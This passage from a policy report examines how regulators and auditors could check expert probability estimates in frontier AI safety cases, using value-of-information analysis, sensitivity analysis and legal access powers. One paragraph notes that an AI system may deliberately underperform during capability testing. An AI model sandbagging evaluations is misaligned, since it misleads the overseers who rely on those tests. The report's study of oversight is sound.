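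Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability. Three techniques that are easy to add to current training, including learning from human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Two others, debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations, had mostly different weaknesses. The comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory, but their advice to value a technique for failing for different reasons than the others is sound. In the invented case, a second layer that fails 33% of the time for entirely unrelated reasons gives 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.099 and passes, whereas the nominally better layer, with a β of 20%, does not.

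Estimating β is difficult even in older industries. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together. Some methods derive β by scoring qualitative features of the design, which replaces one judgment with several smaller ones. The NRC also warns that analysts can distort a decision by overestimating common-cause failure.

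AI developers can at least attack both layers at once. If the layers are independent, 30% of the attackers who beat the first should also beat the second, and the case fails if more than a third do. Reliably telling 30% from 33% would take well over 1,000 attackers who had already beaten the first layer, so a small red team can rule out strong dependence but can't establish independence.

### Importance measures

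Nuclear analysts use importance measures to rank the parts of a plant. Vesely, Davis, Denning and Saltos defined two of them in a 1983 report for the NRC. Risk achievement worth is the risk when a component is out of action, divided by the normal risk. It helps analysts decide which components to keep reliable. Risk reduction worth is the normal risk divided by the risk if the component never failed. It helps them find the most useful improvements.

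In the two-layer example with β at 20%, the normal value of b is 0.118. Losing one layer raises b to 0.3, so each layer has a risk achievement worth of about 2.6. Removing the shared cause lowers b to 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.058, a risk reduction worth of about 2.0. Eliminating all of one layer's independent failures would help slightly less, lowering b only to 0.06. The developer should therefore consider making the layers more different from each other before making either one stronger.

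A safeguard can have a high risk achievement worth because it works well. Losing all the safeguards multiplies the risk by 100 if b is 0.01, but only doubles it if b is 0.5. The best safeguards therefore need the most careful checks that they are running. In NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, an advisory committee points out that different measures give different insights, and that an expert panel makes the final decision about which components count as important. The measures are also calculated as if the other numbers in the model were known, so an error in β would change the ranking.

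### What would it be worth to learn b?

More red-teaming costs money and delays the release. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much a developer would gain by learning more before deciding whether to release. Suppose releasing the model brings 1 unit of benefit a year and each added event does 10 units of harm. If b is the number of added events a year, releasing is worth 1 − 10b and holding the model back is worth 0. Assume the five answers are equally likely values of b.

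| True value of b | Value of releasing | Best decision | Value of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | Release | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Release | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| 0.5 | −4 | Hold back | 0 |
| Average | −0.52 | | 0.28 |

A developer that has to decide now should hold the model back, because releasing it loses 0.52 on average. If the developer could learn b first, it would release the model only when b was low, and would gain 0.28 on average. Learning b is therefore worth 0.28, and no study of b can be worth more.

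This figure is the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, define it as the expected reduction in loss from knowing one input exactly. In terms of gains, the EVPPI of an input x is

EVPPI(x) = E[value of the best decision once x is known] − value of the best decision now,

where E is the average over the possible values of x. "Partial" means that the other inputs may remain uncertain.

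A real experiment gives imperfect information, and its expected benefit can be much smaller. In this example, the developer needs to know only whether E is right. If E is wrong, the average of the other four answers is 0.065, and releasing the model is worth 0.35. A perfect test of E's view would therefore be worth 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, as much as learning b exactly. But suppose the test is a search for a universal jailbreak that would miss one with probability m if E were right, and would never raise a false alarm. The value of the test is then

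0.28 − 0.8m,

or zero if this is negative. A search that misses 10% of the time is worth 0.20. One that misses 35% or more is worth nothing, because even a clean result would leave too much doubt to justify a release. A developer should make this calculation before it pays for a short red-teaming exercise whose result could not change its decision.

### Ranking the judgments

The method is most useful for deciding which of several judgments to examine first. Suppose the number of attempts is equally likely to be 10 or 30 rather than exactly 20, and the cost of an event is equally likely to be 8 or 12.

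| What the developer learns | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost per event | 0 |
| Number of attempts | 0.12 |
| b | 0.28 |
| b and cost per event | 0.32 |
| b and number of attempts | 0.38 |
| All three | 0.38 |

Learning the cost alone is worth nothing, because the developer would hold the model back at either value. If there were only 10 attempts, releasing the model would be worth 1 − 10 × 0.076 = 0.24. There is an even chance of this, so learning the number of attempts is worth 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12. The first experiment should therefore be on b.

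The value of learning two inputs together can differ from the sum of their separate values. The separate values for b and the number of attempts total 0.40, but learning both is worth 0.38. The joint value can also be much higher than the sum. Glynn, Griffin and colleagues (2024), in *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, analysed a cancer model in which two inputs were worth 0.36 and 0.19 QALYs a year separately and 2.41 together. They recommend ranking the most valuable input first, recalculating the value of each remaining input in combination with those already ranked, and continuing until another input adds nothing. In this safety case, b ranks first and the number of attempts second, and the developer can stop there.

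*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) also treats inputs as a group when the same data would inform all of them. An AI developer could group the failure rates of two safeguards that one red team will attack together. Analysts can estimate the value of information from the output of an ordinary simulation, so a developer that already simulates its risk would have little extra work to do.

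The weakest part of the calculation is the exchange rate between benefit and harm. If the harm from each event were set at 20, learning b would be worth only 0.16. The company receives much of the benefit from a release while other people bear most of the harm, so it should not set this rate alone. The method also assumes a decision-maker who cares only about averages, but a public body may reasonably give up more benefit to avoid a rare disaster than the average harm would justify.

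### Changing several inputs at once

The most common sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. Analysts often show the results as a tornado plot, a chart with a bar for each input and the widest bar at the top. With b at its mean of 0.152, changing the number of attempts from 10 to 30 moves the expected number of events from 0.076 to 0.228. This method is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the effect of changing several inputs together or how likely each value is.

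Global methods vary all the inputs together, as NICE's probabilistic analyses do. The two possible numbers of attempts and the five answers for b make ten equally likely combinations, and the expected number of events is above the limit in four of them. When the number of attempts was fixed at 20, it was above the limit for only one of the five answers. The mean is 0.152 in both cases, so reporting only the mean would hide the difference.

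A Sobol index measures how much of the variation in the result comes from each input:

S = Var(E[Y | x]) / Var(Y).

Y is the result, here the expected number of events, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The numerator is the variance of the average result as x changes. In this example, the index is about 0.70 for b and 0.13 for the number of attempts. The remaining 0.17 comes from their interaction, since a high b raises the expected number of events more when many people try.

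Sobol indices are easier to agree on than EVPPI because they don't require anyone to assign a value to harm. However, they measure influence on the result rather than on the decision. If the five answers had ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, b would still have caused some of the variation in the result, but learning b would not have changed the decision, because the case would fail at every value in that range. The standard calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is rarely true in AI risk models.

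### Changing the structure of the model

All these calculations accept the model's equation, which may matter more than any number in it. E's answer of 0.5 came from an even chance of a published universal jailbreak, and implicitly assumes that the jailbreak works for the whole year. An analyst could instead write

b = 0.05 × (1 − f) + f,

where f is the share of attempts that people make while a jailbreak is available, and 0.05 is the failure rate at other times. Suppose that attempts are short and spread evenly over the year. If the developer repairs the safeguards within a month, f is 0.5 × 1/12 ≈ 0.042 and b is about 0.09. The case passes even though E's belief about the jailbreak hasn't changed.

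The new equation breaks even at a repair time of about 38 days, so the regulator should ask for evidence, beyond a written policy, that staff can find and fix a jailbreak in that time. If attempts take months, a jailbreak may also help people who started before it appeared, and the calculation would need to change again.

Analysts have no complete list of alternative model structures to test. They could assign a probability to each structure they consider and average the results, but those probabilities would be further judgments. Clymer and colleagues advise treating a safety case with caution if its conclusion is highly sensitive to the details of the uplift model. It would help if someone who did not build the first model wrote the second.

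### Missing scenarios and shared errors

No calculation on a model can reveal a danger that the model omits. A missing pathway has no Sobol index, importance measure or EVPPI to rank. Some risk models include a "leak" term for harm from unlisted pathways, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. A developer can calculate a break-even value for the leak. If the listed pathways add up to 0.05 events a year and the limit is 0.1, unlisted ones could add another 0.05 before the case failed. This calculation doesn't show whether any unlisted pathway exists. The NRC's guidance on what a risk assessment leaves out includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action, but these can reveal a missing scenario only after people have started using the system.

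An error that all the experts share is just as hard to detect. The whole panel saw the same red-team estimate that the safeguards add 90 days of work. If the true figure is 30 days, all five answers may be too low, and removing one expert at a time would not show it. The developer can calculate how large a shared error would make the case fail. For example, the geometric mean of 0.076 passes, but it would fail if every answer were too low by a third. Finding out whether the answers are too low requires new evidence, such as results from a second red team.

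Value-of-information analysis can make a shared error worse, because an overconfident panel can produce a recommendation not to test its own judgment. If all five experts had confidently put b between 0.01 and 0.05, the calculated value of learning b would have been zero, since none of their answers would change the decision.

Murray and colleagues describe an error that could affect every AI risk model at once. Testers may fail to bring out a system's full ability, or the system may deliberately perform below it. All the estimates that rely on those tests would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other input in a model that explicitly included it.

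### A proposed minimum set

The following sensitivity analyses are a proposal, not an existing requirement. They apply to any judged input that could affect whether a safety case passes.

| Analysis | What the developer reports | Result that calls for more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even | The value at which the decision changes, alone and in combination with other judged inputs | An expert's range includes that value |
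| Averaging rule | The result under the rule fixed in advance, with the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and median beside it | The rules lead to different decisions |
| Omitting experts | The result without each expert in turn | Leaving out one person reverses the decision |
| Dependence | The combined failure rate for several values of β, and the break-even β | The break-even β is below 20% and nobody has attacked the layers together |
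| Value of information | The EVPPI of each input, and the assumed benefits and harms | A feasible experiment is worth more than it costs |
| Structure | The result from at least one different model | The models lead to different decisions |
| Missing risk and shared error | How much of each the case could absorb | The margin is smaller than errors in earlier cases |

The 20% threshold for β is itself a judgment, taken from the value that *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* uses for poorly separated components. Importance measures and Sobol indices are worth adding when a model has dozens of inputs, but a regulator would learn little from them about a case this small.

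The first four analyses need only the experts' answers and a spreadsheet, so developers should run them even on a tight release schedule. If a judgment shows a warning sign in the last column, the developer should have to collect better evidence on it, add a safeguard, or explain in writing why the decision is still sound. The warning sign should not block the release automatically, because a developer could then avoid a block by choosing a panel that always agrees.

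## Who should audit the judgments, and with what powers?

A developer that keeps a full record of b and runs every recommended sensitivity analysis still controls both the record and the analyses. It could leave an expert out of the record or recruit only people who are likely to agree with it. Somebody outside the developer therefore needs to be able to inspect its files, and the law on such access differs greatly between jurisdictions.

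### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly the large-scale harms that those models' advanced abilities could cause. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

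For each systemic risk, signatories must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" with "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods". The estimate can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate", so Anthropic's "very low" would be an acceptable format. Signatories must also use state-of-the-art methods for risk modelling, which means setting out the pathways that could lead to harm.

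The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as best. Neither definition specifies a method, and the Code has no rules on how many experts to ask, how to combine their answers or what to record, so a company could argue that a staff survey qualifies. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, considers the Code's minimum standard far more demanding than current industry practice. That may be true of risk management in general, but the Code has few requirements for judged probabilities.

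Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must contain the risk estimates, a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. It would be easy to add a similar rule for expert judgment, such as requiring the answers of five randomly chosen experts, with their reasons.

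One clause comes close to requiring a check on calibration. Signatories must apply a safety margin that takes into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which no company can do properly unless it has kept its old forecasts.

The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody suitable. It does not require an outsider to check how the company turned the test results into a probability, so METR's review of Anthropic's survey went beyond the Code.

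The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request the documents that the Act requires providers to write, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The article doesn't mention elicitation records, but it would probably cover them if a company used them to justify accepting a risk. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that providers can be fined just for refusing a request. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, the AI Office can also ask a provider to withdraw a model.

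If the documents are not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the evaluators the same access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do. These are strong powers over models, but neither article gives officials an explicit right to interview the people whose judgments the company used.

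An EU official could therefore probably obtain raw answers if the company had kept them. The Code requires signatories to keep descriptions of their tests and safeguards for ten years, and to "keep track of" key decisions in their risk assessments. It is unclear whether these requirements cover questionnaires. The AI Office also prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

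### California, New York and Congress

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mainly on publication. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law gives officials no power to demand the records behind these summaries.

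It does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. During the lawsuit, the Attorney General could try to obtain the raw answers. But the state would need some reason to suspect a summary before suing, and the best evidence might be in those answers.

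An employee could supply that reason. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks when they report to the Attorney General a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. An employee might qualify if the company had counted their missing answer as a "no", provided that assessing such risks was part of their job and the miscount made a published statement materially misleading. The protection covers only employees, so an outside expert on the same panel would not get it.

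In September 2026 California also passed two laws about auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The second, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, it bars them from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing, and lets the agency investigate violations. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor, so neither an auditor nor an official can use it to gain access to a company's files.

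Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. After later amendments, it largely follows California's law. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act focuses on published frameworks and incident reports. The new office may be able to ask for more through its rules, but the act creates no specific right to see experts' answers.

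Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which looks like the most direct way to get raw records. The final wording of each bill would determine how far its regulator could examine expert judgments.

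Without such a law, even a congressman can only ask a company for evidence. On 10 August, Greg Casar (2026) requested the logs from several cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. By his account, the company's reply two weeks later did not include them and left most of his questions at least partly unanswered. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents. Casar called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" as long as the company withheld the logs. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but nobody independent could judge those reasons.

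### What companies promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports in certain circumstances, with few or no redactions. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, and when it introduced the policy, it said its models did not yet require such a review. Anthropic therefore arranged METR's review of the February report voluntarily, as a pilot, and the policy gave no regulator the power to order it. Casar's letter also mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with METR on an independent review of the cybersecurity incidents.

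Promises like these can have some legal force in California. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to follow those frameworks. A company that promised an external review in its framework and then skipped it could face a penalty. It could avoid the penalty by promising nothing specific, or by changing its framework and publishing a justification within 30 days.

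### An audit, step by step

Suppose the developer in the invented example publishes a safety case in which b is 0.065. That gives 0.065 added events a year, which is below the limit of 0.1.

The auditor starts by tracing the number back to the raw answers. The protocol that the developer filed with an outsider lists five experts, but the average uses only four answers, leaving out E's answer of 0.5.

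Tracing every number in a large safety case would take too long, but random sampling alone could miss altered numbers. If a developer had altered 10 of 200 judged numbers, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. The auditor should therefore trace every number that could change the decision, and sample the rest without telling the developer which ones.

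Next, the auditor compares the question the experts were asked with the claim and the wording of the threshold. The specimen question is about one person's chance of getting past the safeguards. If the threshold also covers small groups, the answers don't support the claim, and C's remark that "people share tricks" suggests that b would be higher for groups. The auditor should make this comparison before looking at the answers, because a mismatch is easy to excuse once the result looks reassuring.

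Recomputing the average takes minutes. The auditor uses the original files and separate code to apply the rule that the developer fixed in advance, and gets 0.152, so the case fails.

The developer might reply that E had dropped out for a legitimate reason. The auditor then reruns the risk model with different assumptions, keeping b at 0.065. The expected number of added events is

N × u × 0.065,

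where N is the number of attempts a year and u is the chance that the unprotected system turns a failure into a success. The developer used 20 and 0.05. With u unchanged, the case fails at 31 attempts a year. With 20 attempts, it fails if u is 0.08. An auditor who believes either figure has found a second problem, and could find it only with a working copy of the model.

The auditor should then privately interview the experts with the highest and lowest answers, anyone who changed an answer, and those who refused to take part. In the specimen, that means at least A, D and E. Interviewing only the pessimists would repeat the mistake in Anthropic's follow-ups. The employer should not attend or learn who said what.

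Finally, the auditor puts the question that decides the case to an independent panel. A second panel is less conclusive than it sounds. The five specimen answers have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so if the auditor recruited five more people from the same pool, the gap between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about

√2 × 0.2 / √5 ≈ 0.13.

That is larger than the limit. A second average of 0.03 or 0.28 would therefore not show that the developer had picked a biased panel. Reducing the typical gap to 0.03 would take almost 90 experts on each panel, probably more than anyone could find. The new panel is useful mainly for the reasons its members give. If three of them independently mention a published jailbreak, E no longer looks like an outlier.

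Nuclear regulators and health assessors already do much of this.

| Step | Nuclear practice | Health practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the claim to raw answers | Guidance requires organisers to preserve every expert's input | External Assessment Groups can request details, but submissions often lack them |
| Check the question | Peer reviewers see the plan and training materials before the experts answer | External Assessment Groups can ask for clarification afterwards |
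| Recompute the average | Possible from the preserved answers | Possible if the company supplies individual answers |
| Rerun the risk model | The NRC has its own simplified models | Routine |
| Interview dissenters | Reviewers hear them at the workshops | No standard procedure |
| Ask an independent panel | Rare, though two rival groups estimated earthquake hazards in the 1980s | External Assessment Groups consult their own clinicians |

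The first four steps need analysts who can read a questionnaire and run a simulation, but not specialists in AI or weapons, who are much harder to find. Analysts without that expertise would still catch a missing answer, a changed averaging rule or a question that doesn't match the claim.

### Reviewers that the developer hires

A developer that commissions its own review can start immediately and decide how much to show. METR took about two months to review one section of one report. That is faster than a nuclear study, but slow for a company that publishes such reports every three to six months.

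The drawback is that the developer chooses the reviewer and sets the terms. METR's blunt review shows that a hired reviewer can be candid, but a company that disliked the result could choose someone else next time. Jackson and colleagues report a warning from their workshop that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and later audit it. Such a rule could exclude many of the groups that know the models best, because those groups help companies test them.

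*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how much a reader can conclude from an audit. The lowest is a time-limited audit in which the auditor must take a good deal on trust. The highest involves continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's review seems closest to the first, since METR had only the company's summaries of the follow-up conversations. A label like this would be useful on every published review, because "independently reviewed" can mean anything from an afternoon of reading to a year of work inside the company.

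### Accredited auditors

An auditor that wants the state's designation under SB 813 must be free of the assessed company's control. The company can pay the auditor at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to reach a favorable result, but a subtler one remains because the company can still decide whether to hire the same auditor again.

A field experiment in India suggests that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some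 of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut pollution. An expert's belief is harder to remeasure than a factory's emissions, but an auditor can recheck the first four steps above. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment among the arrangements worth studying for AI.

BSA, a software industry group, objects that a state framework for these organisations is premature. The objection has some merit, since an accredited auditor needs a standard to audit against and there is no agreed standard for risk estimates. But auditors don't need one to check whether a company left out an answer, and they would learn a lot about what the standard should contain by doing the work.

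### A regulator with its own model and staff

A regulator doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, and it can compare companies. If one developer assumes 20 attempts a year and another assumes 200 for the same kind of attack, only someone who sees both cases will notice the difference. A regulator that keeps its own risk model can also run each new case through that model within days.

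Government bodies face other pressures. Participants in the workshop suggested an international assessment body like the IPCC, but noted that governments have pushed the IPCC towards cautious statements. A country that wants its AI companies to win a race might pressure its regulator in the same way.

Secrecy is a limited obstacle to auditing judgments, because the auditor mostly needs questionnaires, answers, reasons and a spreadsheet, and very rarely the model's weights. The regulator can read dangerous evidence on the company's premises. The EU's implementing regulation already requires appointed experts to protect confidential information, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

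The shortage of independent experts is harder to solve. Under the EU regulation, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A strict ban on experts with such contracts would exclude many of the people who have recently red-teamed a frontier model. Demand could also be high. If six developers each published a report every three to six months, and each report needed a panel of five, the auditors would have to fill 60 to 120 places a year. When SaferAI invited 43 experts to one study, nine took part.

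Estimates that don't depend on a particular model could be shared, as seismologists share regional models, which would reduce the demand. For the remaining questions, regulators could let experts with past ties take part if the record discloses those ties and people from the audited company are a minority. This compromises independence, but a panel that has never worked with a frontier model would have its own weaknesses.

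Timing is another reason to involve the regulator early. Under the EU Code, a company doesn't have to supply its Model Report until it puts the model on the market, and in some cases it can send the full version up to 15 business days later. An official may therefore first see the judgments after the public has the model. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but it would need to know about the problem. A regulator that received the protocol before the experts answered could correct a bad question while this was still easy, and would have only the arithmetic left to check in the final week.

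The most promising arrangement combines the last two. The regulator would assign accredited auditors at random and pay them from a levy on developers. Its own staff would keep the risk model and repeat some of the auditors' checks. Developers could still commission their own reviews to find missing answers before the auditor does.

### The Nimrod objection

An elaborate audit can still fail. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, had served as independent adviser.

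Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE handed over the work with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The safety case rated a fuel leak in the area where the fire probably started as "improbable". QinetiQ signed off on the work without checking it properly.

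This is a worrying precedent for the proposals here. The Nimrod had a written argument, a list of hazards, a judged likelihood and an independent reviewer, and together they made people more confident in a dangerous aircraft. AI companies could easily make the same mistake. A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe may start to treat the eleventh safety case as a formality, and a record with a dozen compulsory fields could encourage its staff to fill in the form without thinking carefully about the risks.

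Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand, and written by people who know the system. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. A long provenance record can be compatible with this if the safety case itself stays short and the record is kept separately for anyone who needs to trace a number.

Auditors should also have to recalculate estimates and conduct interviews, rather than certify that the developer followed a process. An auditor who only had to confirm that a field contained an entry would have accepted "improbable". Finding the evidence behind that word, or producing a separate estimate, would have required looking at how often Nimrods leaked fuel.

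Regulators can also test the auditors with planted errors, as SaferAI did with its reviewer. Suppose a regulator plants eight errors in a copy of a safety case, and the auditor finds six of them and nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditor has found about three quarters of each, so the safety case probably has about 12 real errors, three of them not yet found. Real errors are likely to be harder to find, which would make the true number higher. The estimate also leaves out any danger that neither the regulator nor the auditor has imagined, but the test would have exposed an adviser who signed without reading.
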